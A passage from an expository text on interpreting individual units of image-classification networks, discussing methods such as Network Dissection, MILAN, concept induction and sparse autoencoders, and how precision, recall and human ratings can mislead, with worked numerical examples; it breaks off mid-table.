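The strength of the responses matters as well as the sign of the index. One site had an index of −0.78 with shading, which suggests a strong preference for flat shapes, but its responses to all the images being compared were only 0.02 to 0.10. The photographs that excited it most gave 0.30 to 0.42. With texture added, the index still favoured flat shapes but shrank to −0.39. The size of the responses should also be checked when a selectivity index is calculated for a network unit, because the index divides by the response and can be large even when the responses are small.

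The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns whole networks. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on stylised images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often the networks chose the category of the shape or of the texture, and concluded that the networks are biased towards texture. Islam and colleagues object that this test measures only the final answer. In one of their examples, a network trained on stylised images correctly classified a bird by its shape, but a small decoder trained on the network's activations could recover only part of the bird's outline.

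In 2025 researchers disputed the claim of texture bias after suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how much this harmed recognition. This suppression test and the conflict test can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class, giving shape a weight of 0.49 and texture a weight of 0.51. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" scores 0.49 and "elephant" scores 0.51, so the network answers "elephant". The same happens with every such image, so the conflict test gives a texture bias of 100 percent. If we smooth away the texture of an ordinary cat, "cat" still scores 0.49 and every other class scores zero, so the answer is right. If we scramble the outline instead, and dogs and foxes have the same brown fur as cats, all three classes score 0.51 and the network can only pick among them at random. Recognition suffers only when shape is removed, so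 the suppression test indicates that the network depends on shape.

Suppressing one cue can also change another. Blurring an image to remove texture softens the outlines, and cutting it into pieces to destroy the outlines adds new edges along the cuts. A fair comparison has to remove about the same amount of each cue, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that amount.

The same ambiguity applies to single units. If a unit responds to both fur and the outline of a dog, a stylised image will show which has the stronger effect when they conflict, and a suppression test will show whether the unit still responds when one is suppressed. Reporting only that the unit "prefers texture" leaves out information others need to predict its response to a new image.

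## When does a unit deserve a semantic label?

To deserve a semantic label, a unit should respond to most members of the category and to little else. Most of the methods below check only part of this requirement. Tests of semantic labels mostly use photographs in which people have marked what is where, because nobody can draw stimuli that vary "dog" and nothing else.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison between units and annotated photographs. They merged five existing data sets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

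The procedure for each unit is as follows.

1. Run all the images through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest values to fill the gaps.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the mask M.
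5. For each concept, compare M with the set L of pixels that carry the concept's label, using intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as the concept. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, Bau and colleagues keep the one with the highest IoU.

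Take an invented unit, and suppose that all the sums run over the same 10 million pixels. The mask then covers 50,000 of them.

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 80,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 0.18 |
| Bed | 400,000 | 22,000 | 428,000 | 0.05 |
| Yellow | 600,000 | 30,000 | 620,000 | 0.05 |

All three concepts pass, and the unit is labelled a lamp detector. But only 40 percent of the mask lies on lamps, while 60 percent lies on yellow pixels, and the mask misses three quarters of the lamp pixels. "Yellow" scores lower because so many yellow pixels lie outside the mask. The table can't show whether the unit responds to lamps or to small patches of warm light.

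The cut-off of 0.04 is low. The unit would still count as a lamp detector if just over 5,000 pixels of its mask overlapped lamps and nine tenths of the mask lay elsewhere. A randomly placed mask would cover about 400 lamp pixels, so an overlap of 5,000 is good evidence that the unit's activity is related to lamps, but little evidence of anything more specific. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

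The fixed size of the mask also limits the score, because the IoU can't exceed the size of the mask divided by the size of the label. This can leave a perfect detector for a common colour without a label. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, and if one colour covers 12.5 percent of all pixels, a unit that responds only to that colour scores at most 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, which is too low to pass.

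### What a best match can hide

MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues worked, has published the best-matching label for each of the 96 units in one network's first layer. Of the thirteen units that pass the cut-off, six have colour labels, five are labelled "veined" (scores from 0.07 to 0.11), one is labelled "frilly" and one is labelled "sky" (0.06).

A first-layer unit takes its input from a patch only a few pixels wide, which is too small to show whether the patch is part of a sky. The "sky" unit more likely responds to smooth patches of a colour that is common in skies. Another unit in the layer has the label "blue", with a score of 0.05, and the two units may behave similarly. The "veined" units probably respond to thin lines or small changes of colour that are common in photographs of leaves and marble.

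Of the 83 units that fail the cut-off, 19 best match "chequered", 13 "striped" and 4 "ball pit". First layers of image networks consist mostly of striped edge filters and colour-contrast filters, so many of these units are probably edge detectors. Broden has no label for an edge or for a bare arrangement of contours, so Network Dissection can assign only two of the generic rule's four labels, "texture" and "semantic". An edge detector therefore either fails the cut-off or gets the name of something that contains edges.

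Researchers who sorted units by hand could use any labels they liked. One group sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families such as colour contrast, lines, curves, fur and boundaries between objects. They looked at the photographs that activated each unit, images optimised to activate it, and its connections to the layers before and after. They call the families ad hoc, and suspect that some are real but regard others as convenient groupings. They studied some units in detail but spent only a few minutes on many others.

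This group compared its families with the labels from Network Dissection and found many disagreements in the fifth layer. Network Dissection weakly matched units that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors to something else, often an object that a unit so early in the network is unlikely to recognise. Its best match for unit 372 was "cat", but the unit seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. A few minutes' inspection is weak evidence too, but "whiskers" is more plausible at that depth and explains why "cat" was the best match.

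Network Dissection can also assign a label that is too simple. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a fourth-layer unit that people described as "windows" and the procedure labelled "chequered". For another unit in that layer, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the procedure assigned "crosswalk". Both descriptions of each unit could be right, since a façade of windows can look chequered and a crosswalk consists of lines. To decide between the two descriptions of the first unit, a researcher could show it a chessboard and a single round window.

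### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many studies justify a semantic label by showing the images that activate a unit most. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 test images contain a lamp, and that all of the top 100 images for some unit are lamps. Three quantities describe how well the unit detects lamps at a given threshold:

precision = images with lamps above the threshold / all images above the threshold

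recall = images with lamps above the threshold / all images with lamps

false-alarm rate = images without lamps above the threshold / all images without lamps

For this unit, they might change with the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Lamps above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
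| Low | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% | 90% | 10% |

The top 100 images show the unit's behavior only at the threshold in the first row, where it misses 95 percent of the lamps. A lower threshold that detects most of the lamps also includes thousands of other images.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in AlexNet. From 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, they took the 60 that activated each unit most and counted how many belonged to the same class. In the best-known case, 59 of a unit's top 60 were Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. An earlier rule required a precision of only 0.75, so it would label this unit a butterfly detector. But the full set contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so the top 60 gave a recall of 5 percent, and 72 of the butterflies didn't activate the unit at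 all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which recall most exceeds the false-alarm rate. For the butterfly unit, the difference was 0.82, which is high. Yet they report that more than 99 percent of the images above this threshold showed something other than butterflies.

Most of that figure comes from how rare butterflies are. Suppose a unit responds to 90 percent of the butterflies and 8 percent of the other images, which also gives a margin of 0.82. About 1,100 butterflies and 57,600 other images then pass the threshold, so 98 percent of the images that pass are not butterflies. If half of the test images had been butterflies, 92 percent of the images passing the same threshold would have been butterflies. Precision therefore means little unless the study also reports how common the category is. The low recall among the top 60 is a more serious problem for the label,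 because recall is measured on the butterflies alone.

They then tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. In one network, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a bus behind a traffic light may count as a false alarm, but this can hardly explain a score of zero. A more likely reason is that the IoU is calculated pixel by pixel on a different collection of photographs.

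Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They admit that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a fair standard might require a unit to have more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms, at some threshold. The invented lamp unit narrowly fails this standard at its middle threshold.

One reply is that a unit can be useful without detecting a category alone, because the next layer combines many units. If two units each respond to 90 percent of lamps and 10 percent of other images, and their errors are independent, they respond together to 81 percent of lamps but only 1 percent of other images. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to features that are more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes, and they cite an ablation study in which removing selective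 units tended to harm performance most on the matching classes. These are good reasons to think the unit is useful, but they don't justify calling it a "butterfly detector", because readers will expect its activity to show whether a butterfly is present. An accurate label would be "responds to a pattern common on Monarch butterflies".

### Labels in free text

Network Dissection can't find a concept that is missing from its list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes units in phrases of its own. To train it, the researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and had three people describe what the most activating image regions of each unit had in common. MILAN uses these descriptions to estimate two probabilities. The first, p(d | E), is the probability that a person would give the description d to a set of regions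 E. The second, p(d), is the probability that a person would give that description to any unit. The program then looks for the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people seldom use for other units. Suppose that, for one unit, "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "grass near animals" has 0.05 and 0.0005. A captioning program that used only the first probability would choose "animals". With natural logarithms, the full formula gives −1.70 for "animals" and −1.48 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

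On four networks not used to train MILAN, its descriptions were closer to people's than Network Dissection's labels were. On AlexNet, for example, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The paper also shows cases where MILAN failed. It labelled one unit "noodle dishes", while people described the unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. In another case, it described the athletes near a highlighted crowd instead of the crowd itself.

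MILAN describes each unit from only 15 images, all chosen because they activate the unit strongly, and it was trained on descriptions that people wrote for sets chosen in the same way. People and MILAN would both describe the invented lamp unit as "lamps", but their agreement would not show how the unit responds to the other 95 percent of lamps. The MILAN paper calls the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

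### Testing a label on new images

A better check is to collect new images that fit the label and see whether the unit responds. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, did this with concept induction, the rule search that Dalal later used on photographs of crops. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined 64 units in a late layer. As in the crop study, a program compared the images that activated a unit strongly (the positives) with those that activated it little (the negatives). It searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for the best match, scoring each category by its coverage:

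coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / all examples

High coverage is weak evidence when the negatives far outnumber the positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a category that fits none of the images scores 0.99.

The labels therefore need to be tested on new images. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and confirmed the label if at least 80 percent of the results activated the unit at all. For the label "cross walk", 165 of 186 images (89 percent) did so, compared with 29 percent of the images for other labels. They confirmed labels for 20 units. On images held back from this step, 19 of the 20 units responded significantly more strongly to images for their own label than to images for other labels.

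The 80 percent rule measures recall but not false alarms. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another set of scenes and another architecture. They confirmed 32 of 64 units, and 29 of the 32 also passed the significance test. But the confirmed units also responded to between 23 and 78 percent of the images for other labels. The unit labelled "fence" responded to 99 percent of fence images and 78 percent of images for other labels.

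If a unit responds to 78 percent of all images, more than a third of randomly chosen labels would pass the 80 percent rule, assuming 80 independent images per label. The significance test guards against this, and the "fence" unit did respond more strongly to fences. However, with enough images even a small difference becomes significant. Six of the confirmed units share the label "snowy mountain", so the label doesn't show how they differ. It is also nearly the name of one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise.

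In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) gave each label an error margin, which is its false-alarm rate at several activation thresholds. For a unit labelled "buffet", 33 percent of other images activated the unit at all, 12.4 percent activated it above 20 percent of its maximum, and 0.8 percent activated it above 60 percent.

This information is useful, but the paper misinterprets it as meaning that when the "buffet" unit passes the 20 percent threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 percent of cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and 80 of these pass the threshold. Of the other 9,900 images, 12.4 percent, or about 1,230, also pass, so about 94 percent of the detections are wrong. As with the butterflies, the probability that a detection is correct depends on how common the category is.

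The margins also vary between collections of images. On a second set, 25.8 percent of images without a buffet passed the 20 percent threshold, about twice the original figure. Across all labels and thresholds, the second set gave significantly fewer false alarms in 72 of 132 comparisons. Many margins therefore held, but a user can't assume that any particular margin will hold.

The same study supports the argument that partly selective units are useful together. Three units labelled "skyscraper" each responded to at least 94 percent of skyscrapers, but also to between 52 and 70 percent of other images. All three responded together to about 95 percent of skyscrapers and 29 percent of other images, so the group is much more selective than any single unit. If the units' errors were independent, all three would have responded together to only about 20 percent of other images, which means their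 errors are correlated.

### Contrasting similar images

Google image results for other labels are easy to tell apart from pictures of a fence or a buffet. A harder test uses images that don't activate the unit but closely resemble those that do. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. Many of its top images show cats sitting in cartons, so a program given only those images may label the unit "cat".

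For each top image, Bouanani and colleagues find the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than average. They measure similarity with CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into vectors so that a picture and a matching phrase point in similar directions. They then use the pairs in two ways. A language model that can read images receives both sets and has to describe what only the first set contains. Separately, they subtract from each top image's vector x⁺ part of what it shares with its partner's vector x⁻:

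v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

where γ is between 0 and 1 and all the original vectors have length 1. They add up the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the phrase whose vector has the largest product with the sum.

For example, suppose the vectors have only two components, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A photograph of a cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8), so its best label is "cat". Its partner, a cat on a rug, is (0, 1). With γ = 0.5, the subtraction gives (0.6, 0.4), and the best label becomes "carton".

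Subtracting more can make the result worse. If "spider" and "web" point in partly the same direction, removing "spider" also removes some of "web". The method also needs a partner without the relevant feature. If cartons and cats only ever appeared together in photographs, no image could separate the two. Because CLIP chooses the partners, a difference that CLIP doesn't represent may never appear in the pairs.

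Bouanani and colleagues report better labels than earlier methods produced, using three scores to compare them. Diffusion mean activation is the unit's average response to images generated from the label, divided by its highest response to any image in a reference set. AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a random image does, with ties counting as half. The simulation correlation score is the correlation, over real photographs, between the unit's response and another network's estimate of how well each photograph fits the label.

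### Which scores catch a wrong label?

A researcher can check a score by computing it for a label that is deliberately too narrow or too broad. If the score hardly changes, it can't help choose between labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images show dogs, and a unit outputs 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest. "Dog" is then the perfect label. "Poodle" is too narrow because it applies to only 100 of the dog images, and "animal" is too broad because it also applies to 2,000 other images.

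| Score | "Dog" | "Poodle" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mean response to images with the label | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| IoU, counting images | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

If a unit detects dogs, its precision is as high for the label "animal" as for "dog". Its recall and mean response are as high for "poodle" as for "dog", and its AUC is only slightly lower, because a random image is rarely a dog of another breed. Only the IoU and the correlation are clearly lower for both wrong labels.

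A count of classes among the top 60 images measures precision, so it may accept labels that are too broad. The 80 percent rule of concept induction measures recall, and diffusion mean activation is a mean response, so both may accept labels that are too narrow. Of the three scores for contrastive labels, the simulation correlation score is the safest on this test, though it depends on the second network's estimate of what fits the label. Network Dissection uses the IoU, which passes the test. The method's misleading labels come from its limited list of concepts and its low cut-off, which a better formula would not fix.

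### Concepts that switch a unit off

All these methods start from what is present in the images that activate a unit, but a unit may also respond because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's response. A unit can do this with a positive weight from one concept and a negative weight from another. It then responds to the first concept only when the second is missing.

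The top images can't show the full role of a unit that a concept suppresses, because they lack that concept. Hesse and colleagues therefore looked for the image patches that gave the lowest response. They measured the response before rectification, since setting negative values to zero would make a suppressing patch look the same as an irrelevant one. To test the patches, they pasted them into a corner of each unit's 100 most activating images. In VGG-19's last layer before the classifier, the average response was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a suppressing one. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

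The random patch is an important control because pasting anything into a photograph makes it look unusual. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that suppression is common, and the evidence is causal because the experiment changes the input. But it doesn't show what in the patch suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues describe a unit that responds to features of Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed. They based this description on looking at the patches, so it has the same weakness as a label based on top images.

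The label "Border Collie detector" is incomplete for such a unit. In a photograph of both dogs, the unit may stay quiet, and a recall test would count this as an unexplained miss. Hesse and colleagues' analysis of whole networks shows why this can matter. They trained a classifier on skin lesions in which every benign example had a coloured patch beside it, then trained it not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Training it to ignore both cues raised the figure to 43 percent.

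### Units with several meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, so no single label fits them. One unit in the MILAN paper responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description of it left out the cupcakes. According to Bouanani and colleagues, only about 20 percent of units met the criteria for a concise explanation used by FALCON, an earlier labelling method.

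A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if it uses combinations of units. Suppose that unit A responds to dogs and cupcakes, and unit B to cupcakes and cars. If we write the two responses as a pair, a dog gives (1, 0), a cupcake (1, 1) and a car (0, 1). A responds the same way to a dog and a cupcake, and B to a cupcake and a car, but the pair distinguishes all three. This works as long as the concepts rarely appear together.

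Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of a network's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, from which the original values could be recovered exactly. The mixtures held the same information but matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the units did. Single units are therefore much easier to label than random directions in the layer's activations. Other directions may still be easier to label than the units.

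Many researchers now look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of a layer. If h is the list of the layer's activations for one input, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, W · h + b)

ĥ = D · f + c

and training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ fⱼ

The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble h. The second makes it costly to use many features at once, so most values in f are zero for any given input. (Some versions simply keep the K largest values.) The list f is usually much longer than h, which gives each concept a chance to have a feature of its own. In the example, three features would be enough:

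dog = max(0, A − B), car = max(0, B − A), cupcake = max(0, A + B − 1)

Each of these responds to one concept, although neither unit does.

This reduces the problem of mixed meanings, but the features still need labels. Bouanani and colleagues label sparse autoencoder features with the same procedure as ordinary units and judge them by the same three scores. Like a unit, a feature labelled "dog" can miss most dogs, respond to fur, or depend on something being absent. User studies are needed to find out whether people can describe features more easily than units. The list of concepts also depends partly on the number of features and the value of λ, both of which the researcher chooses. With more features, several for different breeds may replace a single one for dogs.

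A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct label. A photograph of a dog beside a car gives A = 1 and B = 1, the same activations as a cupcake. The autoencoder then sets the cupcake feature to 1 and the dog and car features to zero. This reproduces the activations exactly, so training doesn't correct the error, and anyone who reads the labels will conclude that the photograph shows a cupcake.

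## Do people agree with the labels?

People can check whether the images that strongly activate a unit share something they would recognise and describe with its label, which no calculation on an activation map can do. If a rule labels a unit a texture detector, and several people independently describe its images as "gravel", the label has some support. If they see nothing in common, the unit may have no role that people can recognise, or the researcher may have shown them the wrong images.

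Even if everyone agrees on a unit's label, the network may not use the property they recognise. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the network relied largely on about nine filters to recognise each object class. Human annotators could match only 40 percent of these filters to a part of an object, such as a wheel or a leg.

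### Naming what the images share

Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to describe the units of their scene network and of a similar network trained on objects. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the region where the unit responded. The worker typed a name for the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. As a check, Zhou and colleagues included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit only if they marked all three as misfits.

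A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. In each layer, about 60 percent of units had a precision above 75 percent, and Zhou and colleagues counted only these when they compared the six levels across layers. They found a progression from simple elements in early layers to objects and scenes in late ones, but this finding leaves out about 40 percent of the units.

Precision also depends on how broad a name the worker chooses. Suppose 40 of a unit's 60 images show dogs, 15 show cats and 5 show cars. If the worker writes "dog", the unit's precision is 67 percent and it fails the cut-off, but the broader name "animal" would raise its precision to 92 percent, enough to pass.

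The six levels don't match the generic rule's four labels either. Edges belong with "simple elements and colours", but no level is meant for shapes. A worker could put a circle detector under simple elements because circles are simple, or under objects because most of its images show plates and wheels, so these ratings could support an "edge" or "texture" label but not a "shape" label.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues let annotators answer that a filter's top images had no common theme. They studied the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet trained to locate objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class that activated the filter most, with the responding regions highlighted. The annotator then judged whether the highlighted regions covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images. They could answer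 "no", "not sure" or one of three kinds of "yes", for a part of the object, background or something else.

Averaged over the classes, 7 percent of the filters responded consistently to a part, 3 percent to background such as grass, and 10 percent to something else, most often a colour or texture. Most filters fitted no concept. These results are not directly comparable with the 60 percent in Zhou's study, which looked for a theme among each filter's top images overall rather than within each class. A filter that responds only to wheels has a clear theme among its top images overall, but it will probably get a "no" when the annotator sees its top ten images of cats.

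Separating the classes also revealed filters that responded to different things in different classes. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. An annotator who saw only the car images would have called it a wheel detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to something more general that people don't notice.

Two expert annotators each handled half of the classes, plus one class from the other's half so that their answers could be compared. They chose the same answer, out of five options, for 79 percent of the questions they both answered.

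### Predicting the response instead

Names are hard to compare, since one person may write "fur" and another "dog". In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a task that did not require names. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more. The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks, with 30 participants per unit.

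When the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, participants were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they knew the answer on some trials and guessed on the rest, they knew it on about 60 percent of trials, because 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80. They did no better with units from larger networks or from networks trained on larger datasets.

Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme new images. These came from around the 99th percentile, where the stronger image still activates the unit more than almost all other images do. Accuracy dropped nearly to chance for participants whose examples were synthetic images, optimised to activate the unit, instead of photographs. Units that people understood well in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood in the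 harder versions.

Experiments like this are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore looked for a score that needs no human inspection. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most:

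index = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over the pairs of top images

For sim they mainly used LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by the activations they produce in a network trained on photographs.

To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues used it in a program that simulated Zimmermann's test. The program compared each of the two new images with the nine strongly activating examples and chose the image with the closest match. For the two earliest groups of layers they tested in ResNet-50, the program's choices predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were worse for later layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis of image networks to an early layer.

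The index measures how alike a unit's top images look, which is only part of what makes the unit understandable. The top images of a circle detector might show a plate, a car wheel and a ring drawn in ink. People would quickly see the circle, but the index could be low because the images differ in most other ways. A unit that responds to plain blue patches would have a high index. A researcher who kept only units with a high index could therefore discard many shape detectors.

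### Why the strongest images inflate agreement

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters, using photographs in which people had outlined 105 kinds of object part. They turned the filters into detectors for these parts and tested them on the whole collection, counting false alarms as well as hits. They counted a part as represented if the best combination of filters had an average precision above 30 percent, and 34 parts met this threshold. When annotators instead judged the top ten images per class, 59 parts counted as represented.

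Some of the difference arises because the detectors also had to locate each part fairly accurately. But Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think the main reason is that the human test was easier, since it used only the ten strongest responses.

As the last section showed, precision can't expose a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog detector. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that a test with only the top images measures nothing else, because raters never see the other animals that leave the unit inactive. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this score recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

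They tested this score and 17 others by deliberately making good labels worse. In one test, they added each label to random images until twice as many images had it. The score based on top images didn't fall for any unit, while the correlation between label and activation over all images fell for 99.9 percent of units.

Adding a few random images to the top ones helps only partly. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation from 25 top images and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60 percent of units, because a small random sample often misses rare concepts. Suppose the correct label applies to 1 percent of images and a label that is too broad applies to 2 percent. Each random image then has a 1 percent chance of fitting only the broad label. In 78 percent of samples, none of the 25 random images does, and both labels get the same score.

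### Sampling beyond the strongest images

Showing raters every image would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one label on one unit would cost about $600, with three raters for each image in a standard set. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images has a 91 percent chance of containing no lizard.

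They used importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and then correcting for the uneven selection. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 of 1,000 images and weakly to the other 900, and lamps appear in 90 images in each group. A rater who sees only the strong group will find lamps in 90 percent of the images and conclude that "lamp" is an excellent label.

Now show the rater 50 images from each group. On average, 45 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50 contain lamps. Each image from the strong group stands for two images in the full set, and each image from the weak group stands for 18. The estimated number of lamps is therefore

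45 · 2 + 5 · 18 = 180

which is correct. The estimate also shows that half of the lamps produce only a weak response, which the top images had hidden.

In general, if p(x) is the chance of drawing an image in a plain random sample and q(x) is the chance actually used, each rating gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The quantity to estimate here is the correlation between activation and label, which is the average over all images of

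h(x) = [(a(x) − ā)/σₐ] · [(c(x) − c̄)/σ꜀]

where a is the activation, c is 1 if the label fits and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars and sigmas are means and standard deviations. The estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to the size of h(x). Since c is unknown before anyone has rated the images, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated it with SigLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase fits an image. They also gave every image a small extra chance of selection. In their tests, this reached the same accuracy as plain random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

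The method is least reliable for images that both the unit and SigLIP miss. Raters rarely see these images, and when they do, each rating gets a very large weight. The estimate is still right on average, but one unusual image can change it a lot.

Rater error causes a further difficulty. On five units with clear concepts such as lizards, workers gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images show lizards, that error rate produces about 129 false reports and only 9 true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. With an error rate η and a prior probability β that the concept is present, the probability after two raters have both said "yes" is

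(1 − η)²β / [(1 − η)²β + η²(1 − β)]

For η = 0.13 and β = 0.01, this is only 31 percent. If SigLIP's estimate of 0.5 for that image replaces the fixed prior β, the result is 98 percent. Using SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The $720 paid for 1,000 unit-label pairs, with two raters for each of 90 images per pair. The $108,000 is what the same accuracy would have cost without the changes, but nobody ran that version of the study.

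The labels came from five automatic labelling methods, and even the best method's labels predicted activation poorly. When Oikarinen and colleagues used the fixed prior, so that SigLIP didn't influence the ratings, these labels had an average correlation of 0.18 with the activations of 100 units in ResNet-50. That corresponds to about 3 percent of the variation. Rater errors probably lower the figure, and a single yes-or-no concept can't match every change in a unit's response. But a label that looks convincing beside a unit's top images can still predict poorly how the unit responds to other images.

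### Testing the rule's labels on people

None of these studies asked people to check edge, texture, shape and semantic labels produced from map statistics. The closest evidence is discouraging, but it concerns how well people understand a unit, not which label they would give it. Zimmermann and colleagues examined whether people understand a unit more easily when its activation is concentrated in one clear peak. They found no reliable relationship between people's accuracy and measures such as the local contrast of the maps, which is closely related to the spatial gradient. How rarely a unit was active, one of the usual signs of a semantic unit, didn't predict accuracy either.

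A direct test would start by sampling equal numbers of units from every combination of layer and label, because a plain random sample might contain only a handful of units with a rare label. Taking 25 units for each of four labels at three depths gives 300 units. Since equal numbers don't reflect how common each label is in a layer, the researcher has to weight the results by the true proportions before reporting overall agreement.

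For each unit, raters should see images from the whole range of activation, grouped into strong, medium and weak. Each image should be cropped to the receptive field around the strongest response, without an overlay of the activation map. The rule computed its label from that map, so a rater who sees a striped overlay may answer "texture" because of the same stripes that produced the rule's label, regardless of what the photograph shows.

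The raters must not know the rule's label or the unit's layer. After practising on examples with known answers, they choose from "edge", "texture", "shape", "semantic", "mixed" and "none". Without the last two options, they have to put every polysemantic or unintelligible unit in one of the four classes, and some of those answers will match the rule's label by chance.

People are also good at finding patterns in unrelated pictures. The researcher should therefore mix in decoys, sets of randomly chosen images that belong to no unit. If raters find a texture in 20 percent of the decoys, some of their "texture" answers for real units are probably mistaken too. Zhou and colleagues planted their images to check whether workers were paying attention, not to measure this kind of mistake.

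At least five raters should judge each unit, and the researcher can compare their most common answer with the rule's label in a confusion matrix. These invented results are per 100 units, after weighting:

| Rule's label | People: edge | People: texture | People: shape | People: semantic | People: mixed or none | Total |
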